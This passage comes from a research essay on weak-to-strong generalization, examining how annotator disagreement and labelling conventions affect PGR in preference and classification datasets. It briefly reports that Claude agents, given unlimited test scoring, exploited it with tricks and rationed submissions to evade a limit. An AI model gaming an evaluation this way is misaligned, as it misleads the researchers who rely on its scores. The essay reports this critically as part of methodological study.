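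- the labels on which the strong ceiling was least confident, and
- the labels that the strong ceiling got right most confidently.

The students' performance varied widely with the kind of errors in their training labels. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors came from a real weak model, students often improved at first and then began to copy them. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students began copying them much sooner, because length is an easy pattern to learn.

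A simple convention for contested items, such as "whenever a parachute is involved, assume the person wants to land safely", could behave like the errors on long prompts. Plain training would then teach it to the student quickly. An inconsistent group of annotators would produce something closer to random errors, which the student would largely ignore.

The version that places errors where the ceiling is least confident comes closest to an experiment on contested items, though Burns and colleagues plot its results without discussing them separately. An important difference from a real test is that many of the flipped items are just difficult, and their flipped labels are wrong. To match a weak model with 70% accuracy, Burns and colleagues have to flip 30% of the labels. A ceiling with 90% accuracy is wrong on only 10% of the items, so it must be right on at least two thirds of those flipped.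 On the items that really are contested, flipping the gold label replaces one defensible answer with another.

There is some evidence that mismatches between models and people are concentrated on contested items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 language models with human annotators who had labelled the same texts. It counted a text as clear if two annotators agreed and as ambiguous if they didn't, and compared each model's label with a third annotator's. In studies with fairly reliable human labels, agreement averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a text that splits two annotators will tend to split others too. Still, the gap suggests that a good share of a weak supervisor's apparent errors could be on contested items.

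Burns and colleagues also tested what happens when the supervisor's answers are as easy as possible to copy. They ended every prompt with a sentence that gave the supervisor's answer as someone's opinion and asked for the student's own view. Compared with the original tasks, average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped on a few tasks.

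Whether a student disagrees with its supervisor therefore seems to depend heavily on how hard the supervisor is to predict. A student could also learn to predict human labels if the prompt includes clues about the annotator, or if it already knows how a particular group tends to answer. This might help an organisation that wants the student to follow its convention on contested items, but the student would probably also copy the organisation's mistakes on clear ones.

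### Choosing which weak labels to trust

Another approach is to train only on weak labels that are likely to be right. Burns and colleagues tried keeping the 5% to 20% of items in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate. Filtering by confidence also keeps any contested items that the supervisor labels confidently by following a convention.

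EleutherAI tried several other ways of selecting labels, without consistent gains. One was to fit a simple classifier to the strong model's internal representations and drop the 10% of items on which the classifier disagreed most with the weak labels. On contested items, this would tend to remove exceptions to the supervisor's convention, so the remaining labels would follow it more uniformly.

Another experiment was to train the student only on items it was still unsure about. If those items are mostly contested, the supervisor's labels will have the most influence where it is least clear that they should. In a third experiment, EleutherAI used the trained student to relabel the data, then trained a new copy on the result. EleutherAI expects that after many rounds the student would converge on whatever answer comes most naturally to it, whether or not that answer relates to the original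 task.

Lang and colleagues train the student on its own label when its predicted probability of answering correctly is above 0.8. Otherwise, they train it on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. To get these predictions, they recorded which questions the student answered correctly in a science exam dataset, then trained it to estimate its chance of getting any given question right.

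If the gold label on a contested item is a coin flip, an accurate estimate would be about 0.5, and the student would largely reproduce the weak label. The adjustment weights the weak label at 0.9 and the average label of similar items at 0.1, so a weak label of 0.55 becomes 0.575 when that average is 0.80.

This depends on how well the estimate carries over from exam questions, which have right answers, to items that may not. Lang and colleagues trained the estimator only on the exam dataset, then tested how often it ranked questions the student could answer above ones it couldn't. Guessing would score 50%, and the estimator scored 89% on another science dataset, 79% on BoolQ and 48% on a set of mathematics problems. If the estimate is too high on a contested item, the student's own opinion replaces the weak label.

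The method did better than both plain training and the confidence loss on all three datasets Lang and colleagues tested. On BoolQ with GPT-2 as the supervisor, its PGR was 15%, compared with −11% for the confidence loss. With the better supervisor, its PGR was 41%, which fell to 31% without the estimate of what the student knows and to 38% without the adjustment for similar items.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, estimate whether the supervisor is right, rather than whether the student knows the answer. They train a small network on a different dataset with gold labels to predict this from the supervisor's internal state at the end of its answer. They then apply the network to the unlabeled data and keep only the weak labels with the highest scores.

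On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, training on selected weak labels was about as good as training on gold labels in most comparisons. For example, a 14-billion-parameter student reached 87.1% with selected weak labels, 87.0% with the same number of gold labels and 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels.

This method will drop many contested items. In one experiment, Uzunoğlu and colleagues aimed for at most 10% wrong labels and got a cutoff of 0.895, which kept 16% of the data. Suppose an item's gold label comes from one random annotator, and 85% of annotators would choose the same answer. Even the best supervisor matches that label only 85% of the time, so an accurate score would be below the cutoff. But a contested item will score high if its gold label follows a convention that the supervisor has learned, and the student will then learn the convention as if it were a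 fact.

Dropping contested items from the training data doesn't teach the student to abstain on them later. Because the student has trained only on items with dependable answers, it will probably answer a contested one according to its own leaning, perhaps with too much confidence. The discarded items could still be useful for people to review, although many will have been dropped only because they were too hard for the supervisor.

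The chess experiments by Uzunoğlu and colleagues include cases that resemble contested items but can be checked independently. Sometimes the supervisor's move had a high score but differed from the gold move. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, often rated the supervisor's move higher. Replacing these moves with the gold ones, about 5% of the selected labels, slightly reduced the accuracy of all four students tested. So a label that differs from the gold label can still be a good one to learn from. No comparable check exists for an ambiguous sentence or a remark that only some people find offensive.

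### Training on the label distribution

If the student should reproduce the split in people's labels, the most direct approach is to train it on human label distributions. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* describes an earlier comparison in which two simple methods beat more complicated ones. One used the share of votes for each label as a soft label, and the other treated every annotator's label as a separate training example.

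Under cross-entropy, training on an item's individual labels is equivalent to training on a soft label that averages them. Three "yes" labels and two "no" labels give the same average loss as a single soft label of 0.6, whereas a majority vote would turn them into a plain "yes". If many similar items have a 60/40 split, labeling each with one random annotator's answer would teach the student that the answer is "yes" about 60% of the time, while majority labels would mostly teach it that the answer is "yes".

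*SHALA-LLM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on inference items for which Nie and colleagues had collected 100 labels each. The model wrote out a probability for each possible label and got a higher reward the closer these probabilities were to the human split. A second version gave larger rewards for items on which people disagreed more. For comparison, they also rewarded the model for putting as much probability as possible on the majority label.

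| Training | Distance from the human split (lower is better) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 60.3% |
| Majority labels | 0.477 | 69.9% |
| Label distributions | 0.192 | 73.6% |
| Label distributions, larger rewards for ambiguous items | 0.181 | 76.8% |

Training on majority labels made the model more accurate but moved it further from the split among human annotators, and the harm was on the ambiguous items. Wu and colleagues measured how much the model's probabilities overlapped with the annotators', on a scale where 1 means identical. For the model trained on majority labels, the overlap was 0.970 on the least ambiguous items and 0.693 on the most ambiguous ones. The untrained model's overlap on the most ambiguous items was higher, at 0.844.

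On this scale, a model that puts all its probability on one label gets the square root of the share of people who chose that label. A model that was completely certain of a label that 48% of people chose would therefore get an overlap of 0.693. This is an example of sharpening a contested item, and it happened while accuracy was rising.

The larger rewards for ambiguous items may not explain the improvement in the last row of the table. For each item, the training algorithm takes the rewards for several of the model's answers, subtracts their average from each one and divides by their standard deviation. If every reward for an item doubles, the differences and the standard deviation both double, and the factor cancels. The weighting Wu and colleagues describe should therefore have almost no effect, except on items where people agree nearly completely. Differences between training runs might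 account for some of the improvement.

The trained model's prediction can still be far from the human split on a particular item. On one example, 45% of annotators chose entailment, 17% neutral and 38% contradiction. The untrained model predicted contradiction with certainty. After training, its output allowed for several valid readings but gave neutral a probability of 50%.

A student in a weak-to-strong experiment doesn't normally have human label distributions to learn from, but researchers could train the weak supervisor on them instead of on hard gold labels. The supervisor's probabilities should then better reflect how people split, and plain training would move the student's predictions towards those splits. The confidence loss would undo much of this, because it turns a near-even split back into a confident answer.

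One could also train the student on weak labels first and adjust how it treats contested items afterwards. Burns and colleagues found that training on weak labels made the correct answers easier to read from a model's internal representations. A simple classifier fitted to those representations with gold labels averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on the original model and 82% for full training on gold labels. In principle, someone could fit the final classifier to labels from the population whose judgments matter, but this experiment used ordinary gold labels and measured only accuracy.

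### Reasoning training and disagreement

Many recent models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this training helps models predict how annotators will split. It compares DeepSeek-R1 models, which had this training, with conventional chat models built on the same base models. The tasks cover hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies.

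On items where annotators strongly disagreed, the reasoning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. Making them think longer rarely produced a significant improvement. On a random sample of items, the results were mixed. Asking the conventional models to think step by step improved their predictions in about 70% of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

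Ni and colleagues looked at 40 items on which a reasoning model and a conventional one gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the conventional model took into account how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. Training on problems with one right answer may make models more likely to treat other problems as having one too. A student trained this way might be more likely to sharpen or override a weak label on a contested item, but Ni and colleagues only prompted existing models and didn't train any on weak labels.

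None of the reasoning models did well on the disputed items. Ni and colleagues selected items on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so a model that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 17 percentage points. Even the best reasoning model on each dataset was off by more than 19 points on average.

Larger models weren't reliably better at predicting how annotators would split on disputed items. Performance on that task improved with size in only 57% of settings, compared with 87% for predicting the majority label. How the model was asked mattered more than its size. Asking directly what share of annotators would say "yes" gave better predictions on disputed items in 98% of comparisons than asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers.

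## Preference labels as a worked case

A reward model learns to predict which of two chatbot replies a person will prefer, so its gold labels are opinions. In one comparison from MultiPref, a public dataset of such labels, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. A 356-word reply lists factors to consider, and a 53-word reply says it depends on the person. Annotators disagreed about which was better, and neither side clearly made a mistake.

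### Experts and crowd workers

Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 comparisons. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 comparisons on which the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts also agreed with each other. The experts' label still differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and the two pairs named opposite winners on 9.2%. On MT-Bench, another set of chatbot comparisons, the benchmark's authors and outside experts named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 similar cases.

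Two pairs from the same pool would also sometimes favour opposite replies, so these figures don't show by themselves that the pools have different tastes. Suppose 80% of everyone prefers reply A. Two random pairs will then both be unanimous 46% of the time, and in 11% of those cases they will favour opposite replies.

This matters for PGR because chance disagreement, unlike a labelling convention, mostly cancels out. The models' win rates are better evidence of a convention. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would typically change its win rate by only about one point. The pools therefore probably differ, but not by much.

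The ranking of the six models stayed the same, though Jha shows that this was partly luck. Two models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. With ten models spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing rank.

Even if the ranking is unchanged, PGR may still be unreliable, because it can depend on very small differences in accuracy. When Le and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, another preference dataset, the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling was 5.3 points with Llama models and 3.5 points with Qwen models. If a change of annotators reversed 9% of the gold labels, the share of comparisons affected would be larger than either gap.

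### What the disagreements are about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found that annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding cases where no one had more than a slight preference. They then read samples of the disputed comparisons and recorded the causes, often several for one comparison.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
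|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

If one reply contains an error that some annotators missed, the student should agree with the annotators who noticed it, even when that contradicts the weak label. Length and layout are mostly matters of taste, so the student should report how people's preferences split, unless the chatbot's operator has chosen a house style. Annotators can also disagree because the request is unclear. When one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one reply described the server, while the other contained a command prompt and a question about what to do next. Both are valid readings of the request, so the student should flag it as unclear unless the guidelines specify which reading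 to prefer.

Standard reward models don't make these distinctions well. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to score replies for helpfulness, after combining the annotators' ratings into one label. Its scores for the two replies differed on average by 1.57 when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.22 when they disagreed, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie. The model therefore scored disputed pairs more like clear wins than like ties, which amounts to sharpening.

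### How published agreement gets so high

Published agreement for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, both from NVIDIA, is much higher than these disputes suggest. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) had three to five people judge each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

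| Labels included | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.489 |
| The three most similar per comparison, without the 10% of comparisons where even these were far apart | 0.843 |
| The same, without the 22% of comparisons that averaged out to a tie | 0.878 |

Some of this filtering removes careless answers, but it would raise agreement even if no answers were careless. When five people each choose between two replies, at least three must choose the same one. Keeping only three matching votes would therefore produce complete agreement about the winner even if all five had tossed coins.

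Suppose two annotators each give −2, clearly preferring the first reply, and three others give 1, 1 and 2. The dataset keeps only the three most similar judgments, so it records a slight preference for the second reply, and everybody appears to have agreed.

The ratings of individual replies went through similar filtering. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, report that kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the first collection to 0.706 after clearer guidelines, checks on annotators and the selection of the three closest ratings. It reached 0.791 after they dropped the replies that people still rated very differently. Altogether, they excluded about half of the annotations from the dataset. They acknowledge that some differences come from individual preference rather than misunderstanding.

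HelpSteer3 has a kappa of 0.890, again after filtering. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also describes a possible convention. Annotators from the company Scale AI mostly gave firm judgments, while those from Translated, who handled the languages other than English, hedged more often. But Scale AI also supplied the annotators for HelpSteer2, where hedged judgments were common. The other explanation offered, that some prompts were easier, doesn't fit neatly either, because the coding prompts came from the same older source as the multilingual ones and still got firm judgments.

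The written guidelines are a more certain source of conventions. HelpSteer3's guidelines required coding annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established styles. A model trained on those annotators' labels can learn how much these criteria counted, while a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels can only guess or learn it from the supervisor.

Automatic filters also have trouble telling mistakes from opinions. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a tool to flag suspicious labels in several datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in the original HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of preferences from online forums. If 48% of the labels in a two-way choice really were wrong, the labels as a whole would be little better than coin flips. Many of the flagged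 labels may instead be preferences that were hard to predict.

### The experiment with Claude agents

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, Claude agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 with HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 as training data. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with four billion. The test set combined unused HelpSteer comparisons with comparisons from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two benchmarks for reward models.

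The score of 0.23 was the best that two researchers achieved by tuning four existing methods: training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, eliciting the student's judgments without labels, and training the student to write critiques that help the supervisor. The agents' work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

The agents couldn't see the test labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and get a PGR each time. Wen and colleagues say that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Limiting submissions suppressed the resulting tricks only when the agents got around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, they rationed their submissions and used the same tricks.

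Unlimited scoring also let the agents pick up conventions that were absent from the training data. If RewardBench 2 happened to favour shorter replies, an agent could, without knowing this, try many variants and keep the ones that scored well, which would tend to be those that favoured shorter replies.

### Combining the weak label with the student's opinion

One of the agents' methods reached a PGR of 0.78 by treating the weak label as evidence about the right answer rather than as the answer itself. It works as follows:

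1. Ask the untrained strong model which reply is better, using several differently worded prompts and both orders of the replies. Its average leaning becomes a prior, an initial probability that each reply is better.
2. Estimate how often the supervisor is right in different circumstances, such as when it is confident, when the strong model agrees with it, or when the strong model's answers vary between prompts.
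3. Use Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the weak label into a new probability, called the posterior. Make confident posteriors sharper and uncertain ones softer.
4. Train the student on these probabilities, then use its predictions to estimate the supervisor's reliability again and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

For example, suppose the supervisor prefers reply A. On comparisons like this one, it chooses A 70% of the time when A is better and 40% of the time when B is better. Before any sharpening or softening, the new label depends on the prior like this:

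| Strong model's prior for A | New label for A |
|---|---|
| 80% | 88% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 30% |

The same weak label can therefore become a confident label for A, a less confident label for A, or a label for B. This is a sensible way to correct errors. It resembles Dawid and Skene's method for estimating annotators' reliability and, like that method, assumes that each item has one true label. In the necklace comparison, the strong model's prior may be only a preference for short replies. If the supervisor prefers long ones, the method can treat that preference as unreliability, because nothing in the unlabelled data distinguishes a different preference from a mistake.

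According to Wen and colleagues, this method produced the half-point gain in the production trial, which used Claude Sonnet 4. The strong model's preferences between the two replies were too weak to correct many labels. A prior near 50% leaves the supervisor's choice unchanged, as the middle row of the table shows.

Wen and colleagues suspect they asked the model in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice of a single token, A or B. This is plausible, because when Jha changed only the output format, from a structured answer to a single token, a language model judging replies gave the same verdict in both formats on just 47% of comparisons. But the half-point result is also consistent with the strong model having weak preferences because many of the replies were about equally good.

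### Softening labels that are hard to learn

Another method, which the agents called Epiplexity, comes closer to allowing for comparisons with no clear winner. It first splits the training data in half and trains a copy of the strong model on the weak labels for each half. Each copy then predicts labels for the half it wasn't trained on, which gives every comparison a new soft label.

The strong model then trains on the new labels, and the method records how far the loss on each comparison falls between its first and last use in training. The method treats a large drop as a sign of something learnable and a drop near zero as a sign of noise. Labels whose drops rank in the top 60% stay as they are. The rest move towards 0.5, and those with the smallest drops move furthest. A label of 0.9 would become about 0.8 at the 20th percentile, 0.68 at the 10th and 0.5 at the bottom.

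This should help with comparisons whose labels follow no pattern. But the loss also falls little when the model gets an easy comparison right from the start, so the method may soften some of the clearest labels. It may also leave labels that follow a simple convention unchanged, because a rule like "prefer the reply with headings" is easy to learn. And a label of 0.5 is wrong if people split 80 to 20.

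The method's PGR was 0.62, but PGR calculated from accuracies doesn't measure whether the student is suitably unsure. Another method, which reached 0.93, rewards the student for confident answers that stay the same when the replies swap places. If the student is perfectly consistent, a probability of 0.95 earns nine times as much reward as a probability of 0.55, whether or not people agree about the comparison. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the scores don't show that confidence helped. But an agent guided by PGR would have had no reason to prefer the method that allows for uncertainty.

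### What could 0.97 mean?

Overall PGR is an average over clear and contested comparisons, weighted by each group's share of the gap, so several quite different students could have scored 0.97. For the first student in the table, the contested labels are coin flips, so the whole gap is on clear comparisons. For the others, a convention accounts for 20% of the gap.

| What the student learned | PGR on clear comparisons | PGR on contested comparisons | Overall PGR |
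|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all of the task; there is no convention to learn | 0.97 | undefined | 0.97 |
| All of the task and most of the convention | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Less of the task, but more of the convention than the ceiling | 0.85 | 1.45 | 0.97 |
| More of the task than the ceiling, but no more of the convention than the supervisor | 1.21 | 0 | 0.97 |

A student could plausibly have learned the convention better than the ceiling did, because the agents could repeatedly check their predictions against the test labels, and the ceiling had no such help. The student that beat the ceiling on clear comparisons would be the most impressive of the four, but its score would be the same as the others'.

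Some evidence favours the readings in which the student learned most of the task. The best method also did well on mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. It did less well on coding, where Anthropic reports that the second-best method made results worse. The second-best method relied on the strong model's untrained judgments, which were much poorer on code.

The choice of data may also have limited the problem. HelpSteer's filtering removes many openly disputed comparisons, and RM-Bench includes mathematics and code, where one reply may be wrong. Separate PGRs for HelpSteer and for the two benchmarks would be useful, because a convention specific to HelpSteer should help less on the benchmarks. But the agents also received feedback on the benchmarks, so a high PGR there wouldn't rule out that they had learned the benchmarks' conventions.

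The production trial doesn't settle the matter either. According to Anthropic's summary, the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it tested the posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78. If they are right, nobody has reported a production test of the method that reached 0.97.

### Why was PGR so low for ChatGPT's reward models?

Burns and colleagues usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when they trained reward models on ChatGPT data. Each gold label was one labeller's choice between two replies, so contested comparisons could plausibly explain the low figure. They would do so only if the ceiling learned a convention from the gold labels that the student didn't. Random disagreement among labellers isn't enough, because random errors in the test labels shrink the gain and the gap by the same proportion.

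That convention would have to account for a very large share of the gap. Suppose a student recovers half of the gap on clear comparisons, as students often did on the language tasks, and copies its supervisor on contested ones, for a PGR of zero. The convention would then have to account for 80% of the gap to bring the overall PGR down to 10%. A share of 27% would be enough if the student went against the convention and scored as far below the supervisor on contested comparisons as the ceiling scored above it. But this seems less likely, because plain training pushes a student towards the supervisor's labels.

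Burns and colleagues found two other causes by changing the training. One was that students learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR by about five percentage points.

The other was that the base models weren't well prepared for the task. Burns and colleagues first trained them to predict the text of the conversations and replies, ignoring which replies people had preferred. This raised PGR by 10 to 20 points, even though the ceiling model got the same preparation. Together with ideal stopping, it brought PGR to 30–40%.

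The extra text training is strong evidence against the view that conventions explain everything, because it used even the worst-ranked replies and didn't indicate which ones labellers preferred. The model may have gained some knowledge from the replies, since people or stronger models wrote some of them, but that would be knowledge of what good replies look like rather than of one labeller's habits. Ideal stopping is weaker evidence because it relies on the gold labels, which reflect the conventions too.

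If the improved student still only copied its supervisor on contested comparisons and did no better than the ceiling on clear ones, at least 30–40% of the gap must have come from clear comparisons. The remaining 60–70% could come from convention, knowledge that training failed to draw out, or both.

Results on other preference data also suggest that PGR can be high even when labels are messy. Le and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter Llama supervisor and an eight-billion-parameter student. Plain training gave a PGR of 99% on Anthropic Helpful, which is part of HH-RLHF, the dataset with 39% of its labels flagged as suspicious. The same pair of models got 32% on HelpSteer3, which has carefully filtered labels. The comparison covers only two datasets, and HelpSteer3 also has longer prompts and less than a sixth as much training data.

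### Do the ceiling's advantages carry over to other datasets?

If the ceiling's lead over the student came from one dataset's labelling convention, it should shrink when both models are tested on labels from another dataset. Le and colleagues tested each reward model on other datasets of the same broad kind, either helpfulness or harmlessness, so their results allow a rough check of this.

They divide the loss from moving to a new dataset into two parts. For a Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the accuracies were:

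- 72.6% for a strong model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels,
- 61.0% for a strong model trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels, and
- 54.4% for the student, trained on weak labels for HelpSteer3.

Changing the source of the gold labels therefore lowered the score by 11.7 points, and replacing gold labels with weak ones lowered it by another 6.6. Averaged over all pairs of datasets, changing the source lowered the score by 5.22 points. Weak labels lowered it by a further 1.15 points with plain training, 1.05 with the confidence loss, and 2.83 with a method in which the strong model writes reasons to help the weak one choose. The further drop was only 0.23 points with Le and colleagues' own method, which discourages the student's internal representations from drifting from those of the pretrained model.

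So the source of the gold labels mattered more than whether a model trained on gold or weak labels. But the datasets also differ in their prompts and in the style and length of their replies, and one of the helpfulness sets, UltraFeedback, takes its labels from GPT-4 rather than people. We therefore shouldn't attribute all 5.22 points to annotators' conventions.

The ceiling's lead is more informative. With plain training, the ceiling was 1.01 points ahead of the student on the dataset they had trained on and 1.15 points ahead on other datasets. Because the lead didn't shrink, the ceiling seems, on average, to have learned something useful beyond the patterns of one dataset. However, in five of the twelve transfers between helpfulness datasets, the student with weak labels beat the ceiling. This might happen if the ceiling had learned patterns from the gold labels that didn't carry over,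 but most of those differences were about the size of the variation between training runs.

This test can't detect conventions that the datasets share. The longer reply won 56% to 59% of the time in the three helpfulness datasets, but only 34% to 43% of the time in the three harmlessness datasets. Longer replies may often be more helpful, and short refusals may often be safer, but annotators may also favour length too much when judging helpfulness and brevity too much when judging harmlessness. A ceiling that learned such a bias would keep its advantage across every dataset of the same kind.

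MultiPref would allow a cleaner experiment, because its experts and crowd workers judged the same replies. Researchers could train one ceiling model on the experts' labels and another on the crowd workers' labels, then test each model on both sets. If each model did better on labels from its own pool, the size of that advantage would show how much of the gap came from convention, at least for conventions that differ between the two pools.

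## Scoring a student when some items have no single answer

A single PGR can't show how a student treats contested items, so a report on a weak-to-strong experiment needs several figures. Someone preparing one could work in this order:

1. Report accuracy and PGR separately for clear and contested items.
2. Estimate the best accuracy that any model could reach on the test set.
3. Score the contested items against the label distribution.
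4. Repeat the scoring with labels from another pool of annotators, and count how often the student reproduces, sharpens and overrides the weak label.
5. Check whether any signal that needs no gold labels would have predicted the results.

### Separate scores for clear and contested items

Take the earlier test set of 800 clear and 200 contested items, where the contested gold labels follow a convention and the student copies its supervisor on them. Its report would begin like this:

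| Items | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gain / gap | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear | 75% | 87% | 95% | 96 / 160 | 0.60 |
| 200 contested | 60% | 60% | 70% | 0 / 20 | 0 |

The counts matter because a gap of 20 items is too small to support a precise PGR. If the contested gap is close to zero, it is better to give the gain in items and leave out the ratio.

Dropping the contested items and reporting 0.60 would be simpler, but it would hide how students differ on those items. A student that ignores the convention and one that learns it as well as the ceiling would also get 0.60, although the three students give different answers on a fifth of the test set. The student will still encounter contested items in use. Dropping them from the score also makes some training methods look safer than they are. For example, a method that turns every near-even weak label into a confident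 answer loses no points if only clear items count.

### The best attainable accuracy

When gold labels come from individual annotators who disagree, no model can expect to match all of them. The best it can do on an item is to give the majority answer, which fails whenever the annotator belongs to the minority. If p is the share of annotators who would say "yes", this happens with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two shares. Averaging over the items gives

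best attainable accuracy = 1 − E[min(p, 1 − p)]

where E stands for the average. If 20% of the items have p = 0.6 and everyone agrees on the rest, the result is 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92%. A ceiling model with 88% accuracy is then 4 points short of the best possible, rather than 12. (If each gold label is instead a majority vote among five annotators, the figure rises to about 93.7%, because the vote favours the majority answer more often than a single annotator does.)

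Nobody knows p exactly, so we have to estimate it from a sample of labels. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, worked out how much this affects the estimated error. The estimate is too low on average, because a small sample tends to look more one-sided than the population. For example, when p = 0.5, the minority's average share among five annotators is 31%. In the 92% example, five labels per item would give an average estimate of 94.0%, and twenty would give 92.4%.

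This bias shrinks in proportion to the number of labels for items on which most people agree, but only with the square root of that number for items close to an even split. The most contested items therefore need the most labels. The bias can still be small overall. Ushio and colleagues showed that it is at most 0.28 percentage points for the task of classifying 10,000 tiny photographs, with about 50 labels each, as animal or non-animal.

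The original gold labels for the photographs came from people who saw full-size pictures, while the 50 later annotators saw them shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and disagreed more. The estimated minimum error was higher than the 0.05% error of an existing image classifier. No model can have an error below the true minimum, so the new labels must have described a different task. The same could happen if crowdworkers supplied the label distributions for a test set whose gold labels came from trained linguists.

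Ushio and colleagues correct for this with isotonic calibration, which needs one gold label per item:

1. Sort the items by their estimated share of "yes" labels.
2. Replace the shares with new probabilities that never decrease along the list and are otherwise as close as possible to the gold labels, in squared error.
3. Average the smaller of each new probability and its complement.

This works if the original shares rank the items correctly, even if the shares themselves are wrong. The researchers could therefore apply it to 32,829 conference submissions, using average review scores as the shares and accept-or-reject decisions as gold labels. The true optimum is unknown for real data, so they compared calibration methods by adding known amounts of random label noise and checking whether the estimates rose to match. Isotonic calibration was among the best three of ten methods on all three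 datasets that Nie and colleagues had relabelled.

Calibration alone isn't enough. Suppose half the items are clearly "yes" and half are clearly "no", and some method gives every item a 0.5 probability of "yes". These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, since half of the items are "yes", but they imply a minimum error of 50% when the true minimum is zero.

Comparing the ceiling with the best attainable accuracy can also help detect conventions, provided that both are calculated on the contested items alone. In the table above, the ceiling gets 90% of all items right. If people split evenly on the 200 contested items, the best attainable accuracy on the whole set is also 90%, so the overall figures hide the convention. On the contested items, the ceiling gets 70%, well above the attainable 50%.

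### How much emotion-labelling error is out of reach?

Estimates of attainable accuracy can vary widely when each item has few labels. Inoshita (2026) studied the GoEmotions dataset in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*. An average of 3.4 people labelled each text in the dataset, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". With the emotions grouped into seven classes, a widely used public classifier disagreed with a randomly chosen annotator 38.8% of the time. Inoshita then estimated how much of this error no model could have avoided.

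Three labels per text will miss some of the real disagreement, which makes the unavoidable error look too small, but annotators' mistakes add disagreement that makes it look too large. Inoshita modelled these mistakes by assuming that each annotator sometimes gives a label unrelated to the text, and tried several corrections for the small samples. To avoid circular reasoning, the study divided each text's annotators into two groups, using one to estimate the limit and the other to score the classifier.

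The estimated unavoidable share of the error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the corrections. A share above 100% would mean the classifier had beaten the best possible model, so at least some of the estimates must be too high. The lowest estimate across all the settings was about 34%, and Inoshita's only firm claim is that at least about 33% of the error is unavoidable. The same cautious method gave 41% for a dataset on offensive language and 36% for one on irony.

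These shares also depend on the model. GPT-4o-mini, which saw only eight examples, was wrong 52.6% of the time on the seven emotion classes, so the same unavoidable errors made up only 28.5% of its total. It is therefore clearer to report the unavoidable error itself, about 15 points on the cautious estimate, and to give a range. The limit applies only to this pool of annotators and these labels, and grouping the emotions differently would change it.

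### Scoring against the label distribution

Attainable accuracy puts a limit on the score but doesn't measure whether the student knows that people disagree. For that, the Brier score is convenient. If the student gives "yes" a probability of q, its Brier score is (1 − q)² when the label is "yes" and q² when it is "no", so lower is better. When a random annotator supplies the label, the expected score is

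p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term, (q − p)², is the squared distance between the student's probability and the annotators' real split. The second, p(1 − p), depends only on the annotators, so no student can reduce it. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a general version of this decomposition that also covers log loss.

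Because p(1 − p) is the same for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling, it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. With w and c for the supervisor's and the ceiling's probabilities, the Brier version of PGR on an item is

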